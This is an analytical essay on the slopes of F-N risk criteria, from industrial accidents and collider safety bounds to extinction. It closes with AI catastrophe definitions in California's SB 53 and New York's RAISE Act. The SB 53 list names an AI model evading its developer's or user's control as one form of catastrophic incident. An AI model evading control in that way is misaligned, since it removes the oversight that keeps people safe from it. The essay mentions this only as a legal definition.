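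Published interpretations of the industrial accident record disagree about the slope. HSE took past incidents to support a slope of −1 when it designed its screening method, while Danish advisers thought in 1989 that −2 matched experience. From 10 deaths to 1,000, the frequency of accidents with at least that many deaths falls by a factor of 100 at a slope of −1 and by a factor of 10,000 at −2.

We have no reason to expect all hazards to share one slope. A car holds only a few people, so road accidents that kill more than a handful are very rare. An airliner crash may kill everyone on board, so the frequency of crashes with at least N deaths falls slowly until N reaches the aircraft's capacity, then drops sharply. At a chemical plant, the slope depends on how many people live nearby and which way the wind blows.

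If each hazard's criterion line took its slope from that hazard's own accident record, industries more prone to catastrophes would perversely have more lenient limits on them. For example, if two industries' lines both allow an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, but one industry's record has a slope of −0.5 and the other's has a slope of −2, the first industry would be allowed an accident with 1,000 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, and the second only once in 10 million.

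The record also changes when people make a hazard safer. When HSE commissioned its F-N curves for transport, it asked for separate figures for the main-line train accidents that could be prevented by Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which brakes a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast.

Suppose a railway has accidents with 10 or more deaths once every two years and accidents with 100 or more once every 20 years, so its F-N curve has a slope of −1 between those points. If automatic train protection would prevent a fifth of the accidents with 10 or more deaths and four fifths of those with 100 or more, installing it would change the slope to −1.6 without changing anyone's view of how bad a large accident is.

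The slope of the historical record alone cannot show whether large accidents are rare because people hate them or because few places have 1,000 people within reach of a single explosion. A defender of the historical argument could argue that society pays for equipment like ATP because it minds large accidents, so its aversion shows up in the record. But the record also reflects how cheap each kind of accident is to prevent and how many people happen to be within reach of it.

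A criterion line parallel to the record of past accidents is equally demanding at every accident size. This may seem fair to industry, but it is no reason to think the past balance between small and large accidents was right.

### Public concern

HSE has said that society minds one accident that kills 10 people more than 10 accidents that each kill one. If regulators should respond to this concern, the line needs a slope steeper than −1. To get a particular slope, regulators must also assume that concern rises as a specific power of the death toll N, such as N^1.4 or N².

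In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argue from several empirical studies that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what it signals about future trouble, not just on how many people it kills. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it led to major changes in American nuclear regulation. Any formula that weights accidents by N^α, where N is the number of deaths, gives an accident without deaths a weight of zero.

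Reacting to signals can be reasonable. Suppose that 100 plants share a new design, and engineers expect each to have a major accident, killing 200 people, once in 10,000 years, so that expected deaths across all the plants are two a year. A small accident then kills two workers and exposes a design flaw. The engineers revise their estimate to once in 1,000 years, which raises expected deaths to 20 a year. Engineers may learn nothing new when a coach crashes on an icy road and kills 30 people. Weighting accidents by N² gives the coach crash a weight of 900 and the small plant accident a weight of 4, although the plant accident is the better reason for alarm.

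Larger accidents may, on average, be more alarming signals, so the death toll could still serve as a rough measure of the signal. That would justify some slope steeper than −1, but the slope would depend on the hazard. People already know that airliners sometimes crash, so they may learn less from another crash than from a much smaller accident with a new technology.

Research for HSE suggests that the public's extra concern is small when translated into safety spending. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports a study that tried to separate dread from ordinary concern about the size of a risk. Researchers put 78 people in small groups in four British cities. Each participant chose which of two causes of death should become slightly more likely, for example by 10 in 50 million, and then said how large that increase would have to be before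 they switched to the other cause.

Participants first answered knowing only how likely each cause of death already was, not what it was. They then answered again with the causes named, and the change in their answers gave a measure of dread. By this measure, they dreaded murder, train accidents, fires in public places and drowning. But they also gave less priority to causes that were already unlikely to kill them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers concluded that preventing a death should have the same value for all the causes they studied, £1.38 million in 2004 prices.

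In a second study in the same report, people judged as citizens what the government should prioritise. They chose between programmes that differed in the number of deaths prevented (10, 15, 25 or 50), the victims' ages, how long they suffered and who was to blame. Age, blame and long suffering had the most influence. Respondents gave rail passengers much higher priority than car users, but the questions described the car drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths. When the researchers used their model to predict choices without that blame, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing the death of a car user.

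If the whole 16% premium came from train crashes killing about 30 people at once, the matching exponent would be 1.04, since 30^0.04 is about 1.15. An exponent of 2 would make each of those deaths count 30 times as much as a death in a single-fatality accident. The comparison is indirect, because neither study asked people to choose between one accident with many deaths and many accidents with one death each.

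In the report's literature review, the economist Michael Spackman distinguishes between people as users and as citizens. The scale of accidents may matter to citizens or the media but matter less to someone thinking mainly about their own safety. A train passenger's own risk can be the same whether she would die alone or with 100 others, but as a voter she might still think the larger accident would be worse for the country. A regulator who wants a steep slope has to rely on her opinion as a voter.

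Some public objections to catastrophes don't fit any slope. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a proposed liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. A technical study found the site very safe, but put the largest credible accident at up to 70,000 deaths. The political process ended in a requirement to build the terminal away from any city, which ruled out Oxnard. People who object to the possibility of such an accident, whatever its probability, want a cut-off. Even the Dutch line, extended to 70,000 deaths, would allow one such accident in 4.9 trillion years.

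Deaths can also be concentrated in one group without happening in one accident. Lathrop points out that a technology that kills 100 people scattered around the United States may be accepted as a necessary evil, but that the deaths matter more if all 100 people are poor or all work with asbestos. An F-N curve is the same whether 100 separate deaths occur among asbestos workers or among people with no such connection.

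He also criticises risk analysts who assume that the goal is to minimise expected deaths and conclude that a government doing something else must be confused. The analysts' goal might be too narrow. That is a fair warning against dismissing public concern, but it supports looking at blame, fairness and control directly rather than using a steeper slope, which would address none of them.

### Uncertainty about large accidents

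Trbojevic defends a slope of −2 as a precaution because large accidents are the least well understood. They are rare, so analysts have few records and must estimate their frequency from models. If those estimates could be badly wrong, a regulator might want a safety margin that grows with the death toll.

A −2 line provides a margin for error, since at N deaths it is N times stricter than a −1 line with the same limit at one death. That margin is sensible only if uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to N.

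Uncertainty about how often an accident will happen often doesn't increase with the number of people it could kill. Airlines have decades of data on crashes that kill 150 people, while nobody may have any data on a new chemical process that could kill five. A steeper slope meant to allow for uncertainty would still give the airliner the larger margin. It would also give two plants the same margin if their accidents would kill the same number of people, even if one has been running for 40 years and the other has not opened.

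A regulator can allow for uncertainty in the frequency estimate instead of in the criterion line. Suppose an analyst thinks an accident's true frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in 1 million. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two frequencies is about 1 in 20,000, five times higher. A regulator who cares only about expected deaths should use the average. If further research shows that the lower frequency is right, the estimate falls and the operator benefits. If the line had a margin built in, the limit would stay the same after that research.

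The table shows how uncertain frequency estimates would have to be to justify each slope. It assumes that analysts report a central estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, that their errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), and that the frequency of accidents with one death is known exactly. Each entry is the number by which the central estimate would have to be multiplied to reach the 95th percentile, the value that the true frequency has a 5% chance of exceeding.

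| Slope | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| −1.4 | 9 | 24 | 48 |
| −2 | 34 | 147 | 452 |

Uncertainty about an accident's frequency is a good reason for a lower limit, but it justifies a slope of −2 only if it is enormous. For an accident with 100 deaths, the frequency would have to be one that could plausibly be about 147 times the central estimate. Errors of a factor of 10 either way would justify a slope of only about −1.2, yet they are enough for two teams at opposite ends of the range to differ by a factor of 100, which Duijm said can easily happen with rare accidents.

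A steep slope may also count the same uncertainty twice, because the risk estimate it is applied to can already include a margin. O'Donnell explains that HSE's assessments for planning around hazardous sites generally use a "cautious best estimate", while an operator studying its own site may aim for a best estimate. HSE also has to assume that a site holds the full quantity of each substance it has legal consent to store, because the operator could store that much at any time.

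For example, suppose the best estimate for an accident with 100 deaths is once in 500,000 years, and the cautious estimate is once in 100,000 years. On the line 0.01/N, the limit is once in 10,000 years, and the site passes on either estimate. On 0.01/N², the limit is once in 1 million years, and the site is at twice the limit on the best estimate and 10 times the limit on the cautious one. A regulator who adopted the steeper line as a precaution would have to decide whether analysts should stop using cautious estimates.

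Still, a fixed margin in the line leaves less to argue about. This is useful because operators have an incentive to claim that their estimates are precise, and a regulator may not have the expertise to challenge them. But the margin also pushes the limit down to frequencies that nobody can check. If an analyst could have overlooked something that would cause a 1,000-death accident once in 10 million years, no calculation can show convincingly that the site meets a limit of once in a billion years.

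### The equal value of lives

The main moral argument against a steep slope is that each death is equally bad, whether or not other people die at the same time. Money spent preventing one accident can't be spent preventing others, so a government that wants to save as many lives as possible should spend its money where it prevents the most expected deaths. It should therefore count deaths equally, which means a slope of −1 for single-outcome systems.

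Suppose a regulator can remove either a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 10 people or a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of one that kills 1,000. Removing either saves 0.01 expected deaths a year. With N² weights, removing the first is worth 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 and removing the second is worth 0.00001 × 1,000² = 10, a hundred times as much. The table converts these weights into money, using the £1.38 million that Chilton and colleagues recommend for preventing one death.

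| Exponent | Value of removing the 10-death risk, per year | Value of removing the 1,000-death risk, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,800 | £13,800 | 1 |
| 1.2 | £21,900 | £54,900 | 2.5 |
| 1.4 | £34,700 | £218,700 | 6.3 |
| 2 | £138,000 | £13.8 million | 100 |

A government that applied the last row would pay up to £13.8 million a year to prevent 0.01 expected deaths. If road improvements can prevent a death for £1.38 million, the same money would save 10 people a year. That is 1,000 times as many lives, on average, as preventing the large accident would save.

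Someone who accepts that lives are equal can still object that deaths aren't the only harm. An accident that kills 1,000 people may also destroy a town, leave children without relatives to look after them and overwhelm hospitals. Equal concern for everyone is a reason to count those harms too.

The slope this justifies depends on the size of the extra harm. If losing 1,000 people together does further damage as bad as another 1,000 deaths, the accident counts as much as 2,000 single deaths, and the matching exponent is log 2,000/log 1,000, or 1.1. If the further damage is nine times as bad as the deaths, the exponent is 1.33. An exponent of 2 would require damage as bad as 999,000 additional deaths. Some of the further damage may already be counted in N, because patients who die when hospitals are overwhelmed belong in the estimated death toll.

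Lathrop describes a 1980 model by Sam Bodily that accounted for several of these concerns together, including the number of casualties per accident, how many people share the risk and how voluntary it is. In Bodily's examples, the effective value of a life varied by 170%. With N² weighting, the death toll alone makes the weight on each death 900% higher in an accident with 10 deaths than in an accident with one.

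Fairness between individuals can even be a reason for a slope shallower than −1. Lathrop reports that Ralph Keeney defined equity as a preference for giving people more equal chances of dying. Keeney showed that, under certain consistency conditions, someone with this preference would choose a technology with a small chance of many deaths over one with a large chance of few, if both had the same expected number of deaths.

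An example with two people shows why. Under one plan, Ann has a 20% chance of dying and Bob has none. Under another, each has an independent 10% chance. Both plans have 0.2 expected deaths, but the equal plan has an 18% chance of exactly one death and a 1% chance of two. If two deaths together count as W single deaths, the equal plan scores 0.18 + 0.01W and the unequal plan scores 0.2, so the equal plan is better only if W is below 2. With N² weights, W is 4, so the regulator should choose the plan that puts all the risk on Ann.

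Lathrop notes that Keeney's result seems to conflict with the public's general aversion to catastrophe. The two don't always conflict. If there were a 20% chance that exactly one of two people would die, chosen by a coin toss, each would face a 10% risk and there would be no chance of both dying. A regulator can also protect people at high risk with a separate limit on individual risk, as Britain and the Netherlands do. But a regulator who relies only on weighted death tolls cannot be strongly averse to catastrophe and also prefer to spread independent risks evenly.

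### A survey of nuclear safety staff

One attempt to measure aversion directly started from work by F. R. Farmer, a British engineer. In 1967 he drew lines of equal risk on a chart that plotted the size of a radioactive release against how often it might happen. His general idea used a slope of −1, but the line he proposed was steeper.

Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, expresses Farmer's lines with the formula

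V = p^(1−a) × x

where V is the value of the risk, p is the accident's probability, x is the loss and a is the degree of aversion. Along a line of equal risk V is constant, so p is proportional to x^(−1/(1−a)) and the slope is −1/(1−a). If a is 0, the slope is −1. Farmer's own line has a at about one third, which gives −1.5. An a of 0.5 gives −2.

Momal asked colleagues at IRSN, the French institute for nuclear safety, how much an accident's probability would have to fall to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 and 10. Someone who would halve the probability to halve the risk is risk neutral, while someone who would divide the probability by 4 has an a of 0.5, because 4^0.5 is 2.

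The questions covered a severe accident with a controlled release of radioactivity and a major accident with a release comparable to Fukushima's. Momal first interviewed four colleagues who knew IRSN's accident cost estimates well. He then gave a written questionnaire to two groups who had just heard a 45-minute presentation on those costs, and received 37 replies.

| Answers | Severe accident: average a | Slope | Major accident: average a | Slope |
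|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four interviews | 0.35 | −1.5 | 0.41 | −1.7 |
| Questionnaires, without neutral answers | 0.40 to 0.45 | −1.7 to −1.8 | above 0.6 | steeper than −2.5 |
| All 37 questionnaires, reconstructed from grouped answers | about 0.23 | −1.3 | about 0.44 | −1.8 |

How neutral answers are treated makes a large difference. Eleven of the 37 respondents gave neutral answers for both accidents, and another eight did so for the severe one only. Momal suspected that many of these 19 had copied the number in the question. Most respondents found the questionnaire extremely difficult and treated it like a school test with a correct answer. Others appear to have squared the number or multiplied it by 10. This looks equally mechanical, but those replies count as evidence of aversion. Momal concluded that face-to-face interviews would work better.

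Another problem with using these numbers to choose a slope for an F-N line is that the questions varied only the probability of a fixed accident, so respondents never compared death tolls. The slope comes from the assumption that V is proportional to the loss. Momal's formula gives rarer accidents more weight relative to their expected loss. With a at one third, it multiplies the expected loss by 10 for an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and by 100 for one with a probability of 1 in 1 million, whether the accident would kill one person or 1,000.

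As a result, two regulators can agree on a slope of −2 but disagree about how much safety is worth. Under Momal's formula with a at 0.5, removing the 1,000-death risk in the earlier example is worth 10 times as much as removing the 10-death risk. With N² weights, it is worth 100 times as much. Both rules give the same lines of equal risk, but they differ in how much worse a higher line is.

The formula also makes the total depend on how an analyst describes an accident. If a is 0.5, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fixed loss counts as 0.01 times the loss, because the square root of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01. If the analyst splits the same accident into 100 scenarios, each with a 1 in 1 million chance, each counts as 0.001 times the loss and together they count as 0.1 times the loss. The risk appears 10 times larger even though the plant is the same.

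## How far does the allowed frequency fall at very large death tolls?

Changing the slope from −1 to −2 lowers the British frequency limit by a factor of 20 for an accident that kills 1,000 people, and by a factor of 166 million for one that kills everyone alive. The two lines meet at the anchor point and diverge above it.

The table shows the limits at very large death tolls for three lines through the anchor point (50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year) and for the Dutch line for hazardous sites. The limits are yearly frequencies, so 10^−12 means one in a trillion a year.

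| Deaths N | Slope −1: 0.01/N | Slope −1.5: 0.0707/N^1.5 | Slope −2: 0.5/N² | Dutch line: 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−4 | 4 × 10^−7 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10^−5 | 2.2 × 10^−6 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 × 10^−9 |
| 1 million | 1 × 10^−8 | 7.1 × 10^−11 | 5 × 10^−13 | 1 × 10^−15 |
| 1 billion | 1 × 10^−11 | 2.2 × 10^−15 | 5 × 10^−19 | 1 × 10^−21 |
| 8.3 billion | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 9.4 × 10^−17 | 7.3 × 10^−21 | 1.5 × 10^−23 |

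At 8.3 billion deaths, even the line with a slope of −1 allows only one accident in 830 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. An activity that ran exactly at that limit for 50 years would have a 6 in 100 billion chance of killing everyone.

If an F-N criterion line stays anchored at N₀ deaths, changing its slope from −1 to −2 divides the allowed frequency at N deaths by N/N₀. More generally, steepening the slope by d divides the allowed frequency by (N/N₀)^d. A change from −1 to −1.5 therefore divides it by the square root of N/N₀, which is about 12,900 when N₀ is 50 and N is 8.3 billion.

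Small differences in slope change the allowed frequency more as the line extends further from its anchor. In the previous section, a record of 35 accidents could only narrow the true slope to between −0.8 and −1.6. Lines with those two slopes through the British anchor differ by a factor of 11 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 3.8 million at 8.3 billion deaths. Moving the anchor also has a larger effect on a steeper line. If it moves from 50 deaths to the 500 that the 1991 committee used, at the same frequency, every limit rises tenfold with a slope of −1 and a hundredfold with a slope of −2.

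Dividing the British limit, 0.01/N, by the Dutch limit, 0.001/N², gives 10N, so the Dutch line is 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths and 83 billion times stricter at 8.3 billion. The lines already differ by a factor of 500 at the British anchor of 50 deaths, and the difference in slope multiplies that gap by 166 million at 8.3 billion deaths. The 83-billion-fold difference comes from extending formulas meant for chemical plants, and no official in either country chose it.

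### What the tail adds to expected deaths

The next table gives the expected deaths per year from an activity whose F-N curve follows each line, first up to 1,000 deaths and then up to the whole world population.

| Line | Ending at 1,000 deaths | Ending at 8.3 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/N | 0.075 | 0.234 | 0.159 |
| 0.0707/N^1.5 | 0.180 | 0.185 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5/N² | 0.8220 | 0.8225 | 0.0005 |
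| 0.001/N² (Dutch) | 0.001644 | 0.001645 | 0.000001 |

On the line with slope −1, adding every possible catastrophe only triples the permitted total of expected deaths. But accidents that kill at least 1,000 people then account for 72% of that total, and those that kill at least 1 million account for 43%. On the line 0.5/N², accidents that kill at least 1,000 people account for about 0.1% of expected deaths.

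These totals are for one activity. Giving each chemical site its own allowance is reasonable partly because two distant sites threaten different people, but a global catastrophe would kill the same 8.3 billion people whichever activity caused it. If 1,000 activities were each at the limit of 1.2 × 10^−12 a year, their combined frequency would be 1.2 × 10^−9 a year. A regulator who wanted 0.01/N to limit the total risk to humanity would have to divide the allowance of 1.2 × 10^−12 among all the activities that could cause such a catastrophe.

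### Beyond the range of the official criteria

The official Dutch texts stop at 1,000 deaths. The decree on hazardous sites (*Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, Staatsblad, 2004) defines group risk as the yearly chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people inside a site's "influence area" die. A regulation for transport routes (Staatscourant, 2012) defines its line as the one joining three points, at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. These points span a factor of 100, and extending the line to 8.3 billion deaths would add a further factor of 8.3 million.

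HSE's warning about using its criteria for burst dams applies even more strongly to human extinction. HSE also called the criteria guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" rather than rigid benchmarks. We therefore can't infer from the extended lines what either government would tolerate, only what follows from applying the same trade-off between frequency and deaths at every scale.

The more familiar limits on individual risk work badly for global catastrophes, which is a reason to try extending the F-N line to them. HSE regards a 1 in a million chance of death per year as very low for one person. If that chance came entirely from an event that would kill everyone, the expected toll would be 8,300 deaths a year, and the event would be 830,000 times more frequent than the 0.01/N line allows.

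### Kent and the collider bounds

Physicists had to consider what chance of extinction was acceptable when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to run the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Two groups of physicists, led by Busza and by Dar, gave theoretical reasons why this could not happen and also calculated upper bounds on its probability. Busza's group used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for 4.5 billion years, and Dar's group used the observed rate of exploding stars.

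The physicist Adrian Kent objected that these bounds were not reassuring on their own. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003, first posted in 2000), he multiplied them by the world population, then about 6 billion. The table gives the results for ten years of operation. The last column spreads each bound evenly over the ten years and compares the annual figure with 0.01/N at today's population.

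| Bound | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound | Multiple of the 0.01/N limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza's group, strongest | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 | 1.7 |
| Dar's group, main bound | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 | 1,700 |
| Busza's group, middle | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 | 170,000 |
| Busza's group, weakest | 1 × 10^−5 | 60,000 | 830,000 |

The last column shows that none of the bounds was low enough to demonstrate compliance with even the most lenient line in the first table. It doesn't show that the collider broke any limit. As Kent stressed, the true risk may well have been zero, because an upper bound is not an estimate.

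Busza's group first said its bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the group recalculated the bounds, making them ten times tighter, and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal account of the dispute, gives the weakest revised bound as 1 in 50,000. In 2015, Kent corrected that figure, which he had misstated, to 1 in 100,000.

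To justify using expected deaths, he first argues that Brookhaven would not have been allowed to run an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He then argues that a small chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number, provided that losing N people is at least N times as bad as losing one and society doesn't like gambling with lives. So a risk at the main bound of Dar's group would have been at least as unacceptable as 120 certain deaths.

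A slope of −1 depends on multiplying probability by the number of deaths at every death toll. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world population. Someone who accepts the multiplication for 50 deaths but rejects it for 6 billion needs to explain where it stops being valid, and why.

Kent also derived a limit from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep looking for ways to reduce the most exposed people's annual risk of serious harm until it fell below 1 in a million. He assumed a typical event would kill about five people and scaled the limit to the world population, which gave a limit of about 10^−15 a year. He thought an acceptable risk should be well below that.

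In F-N terms, his calculation uses an anchor of five deaths and a slope of −1, so k is 0.000005, or 2,000 times lower than the British 0.01. The policies of two British public bodies therefore lead to very different limits even with the same slope. Five deaths is an uncertain choice because the most exposed group could number from a few people to a few hundred. If the anchor were 100 deaths, the limit would be 20 times higher. With a slope of −2 through his five-death anchor, the limit at 8.3 billion deaths would be 3.6 × 10^−25, stricter than the Dutch line.

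People involved in collider policy had discussed a much more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the resulting natural risk of extinction at 10^−8 to 10^−9 a year. The test accepts an artificial extinction risk below about 10^−9 a year, which is 830 times the limit set by the 0.01/N line. Kent replied that unavoidable natural risks don't normally justify imposing avoidable ones. For example, everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

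The asteroid comparison is more useful for setting priorities. If natural events have a 10^−9 chance of ending humanity each year, reducing an artificial risk from 10^−12 to 10^−20 lowers the total risk by only about a thousandth. Spending the money on tracking asteroids might do more good.

According to a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or oceans had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, suspected that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Three in a million is about 2.5 million times the yearly limit on the 0.01/N line, although Compton was judging a single wartime project.

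The public case for the collider had been that its risk was negligible. Kent conceded that benefits could justify accepting some risk, but he thought they could not make it negligible.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nobody can measure a frequency of 10^−12 a year from accident records. Someone has to derive it from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

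P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds one in a million to the overall probability, which comes to about 1,000 times the reported figure. Lowering the report's estimate further would hardly change this total.

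A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though they have every reason to get the arithmetic right. Experts in physics make serious mistakes too. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their calculations.

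The analysis by Dar's group needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the bound it produced. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in earlier analyses after RHIC had been running for five years. Those analyses had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected bound was 10^−12 a year. At 8.3 billion deaths, this would just meet the line with slope −1, but it is about 140 million times the limit set by the line with slope −2.

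The best remedy Ord and colleagues offer is to add independent arguments. The safety analysis for black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) did this in three stages. The first argument was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge. The third was that if they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

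The next table applies the idea to the extended lines. The third column is for a single argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. It shows the highest chance of catastrophe, given a flawed argument, that would still meet the limit. The last column shows how many independent arguments of this quality an operator would need if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 once all of them had failed. Neither column includes any risk that remains if an argument is sound.

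| Line | Yearly limit at 8.3 billion | Highest chance of catastrophe if flawed | Arguments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope −1 | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 1.2 × 10^−9 | 3 |
| Slope −1.5 | 9.4 × 10^−17 | 9.4 × 10^−14 | 5 |
| Slope −2 | 7.3 × 10^−21 | 7.3 × 10^−18 | 6 |
| Dutch line | 1.5 × 10^−23 | 1.5 × 10^−20 | 7 |

The LHC analysis suggests that three arguments may be possible, but their failures have to be independent. Kent noted that the theoretical case for RHIC's safety and the bounds from astronomy were not independent, because the bounds also relied on theory. If one mistaken assumption can undermine every argument, adding arguments reduces the risk much less than the table implies.

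A steeper slope makes no practical difference once the allowed frequency is too low for anyone to demonstrate. Suppose the best available argument about a new hazard cannot rule out a one in a million yearly chance of an accident. The line 0.01/N falls below that level at 10,000 deaths, 0.0707/N^1.5 at about 1,700, 0.5/N² at about 700 and the Dutch line at about 32. If an activity could cause a larger accident, no operator could show that it complied, so the criterion would in effect ban it. The slope would determine where the ban began, but an extinction limit of 10^−12 would have the same practical effect as one of 10^−23.

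This applies more to some activities than others. If only 200 people are within reach of a chemical store, the argument that it can't kill a billion people is very secure. Ord and colleagues likewise deny that their reasoning would forbid someone from dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for that to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also accept that some small probabilities are reliable, since lottery operators calculate them successfully.

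A flawed argument can overstate an ordinary probability, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any replacement will be higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC's black-hole analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. A yearly risk of 10^−40 would meet the Dutch limit for extinction by a factor of more than 10^17. But the chance that the underlying physics is wrong is far larger than 10^−40, so a regulator would learn almost nothing by comparing that number with any of the lines.

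Regulators already allow for this kind of doubt at smaller scales. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) for dams advise against basing decisions solely on where a risk falls on an F-N chart, and say that decision makers should also consider how confident they are in the estimate. HSE goes further when the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, assuming that the event will happen and concentrating on the consequences. For an unprecedented global catastrophe, HSE's approach would mean setting the F-N line aside and asking whether anything could justify the activity.

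### Counting future lives

So far the horizontal axis has ended at 8.3 billion because that is how many people are alive. But extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and someone who counts those lives as losses has to place extinction much further to the right.

Kent roughly estimated how much further the limit falls if future lives count the same as present ones. If about 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent about 10^17 lives. He ignored the possibility of settling other planets, which could make the number much larger. Counting those lives lowered his own limit from 10^−15 to 10^−22 a year.

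| Line | Extinction at 8.3 billion | Extinction at 10^17 | Limit falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope −1 | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 1 × 10^−19 | 12 million |
| Slope −1.5 | 9.4 × 10^−17 | 2.2 × 10^−27 | 42 billion |
| Slope −2 | 7.3 × 10^−21 | 5 × 10^−35 | 145 trillion |
| Dutch line | 1.5 × 10^−23 | 1 × 10^−37 | 145 trillion |

A steeper slope also magnifies disagreements about how many future lives extinction would prevent. If humanity would otherwise last only a million more years, extinction would prevent 10^14 lives instead of 10^17. That raises the allowed frequency 1,000-fold at a slope of −1, about 32,000-fold at −1.5 and a million-fold at −2.

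Kent suggests deciding whether to include future lives on the axis by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Suppose one catastrophe kills 8.2 billion people and the 100 million survivors rebuild, while another kills all 8.3 billion. If only deaths count, the allowed frequency of the second is about 1% lower than that of the first at a slope of −1 and 2% lower at −2. If future lives count too, the first toll stays at 8.2 billion but the second rises to 10^17, so the second catastrophe's allowed frequency is 12 million times lower even at −1.

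Official policy doesn't settle how many deaths extinction should count as. HSE listed the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the concerns that had no agreed weights. Kent finds some support for counting future people in the radiation board's rule that they should have at least as much protection as people living now. But the board was writing about buried waste, which could harm people who will exist. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and whether that is a loss to them is a separate question. A regulator could therefore follow the board's rule and still count extinction as 8.3 billion deaths.

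## What would each slope permit for mass-casualty AI events?

California and New York both define an AI catastrophe partly by a toll of 50 people, which almost matches HSE's anchor point. Neither state attaches a frequency to that toll. To work out what an F-N line would permit for AI, someone has to supply one, either by borrowing a line from another industry or by deciding how much risk of catastrophe is tolerable.

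### Death tolls in AI law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

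- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Unlike HSE's anchor, California's toll includes serious injuries. An incident that killed three people and seriously injured 48 would therefore count, although an F-N curve would record it as three deaths. The word "material" implies a minimum probability, but the act gives no number for it. A court would probably regard a 1 in 100 chance as material and a 1 in a trillion chance as immaterial, but the threshold could lie anywhere in the wide range between them.

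Both states started with a higher toll. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft of SB 53 that set the toll at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act set it at 100 deaths when the governor signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced New York's definition with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that enforcement will begin in January 2027. Neither law includes a frequency, so lowering the toll only brought smaller incidents under the definition.

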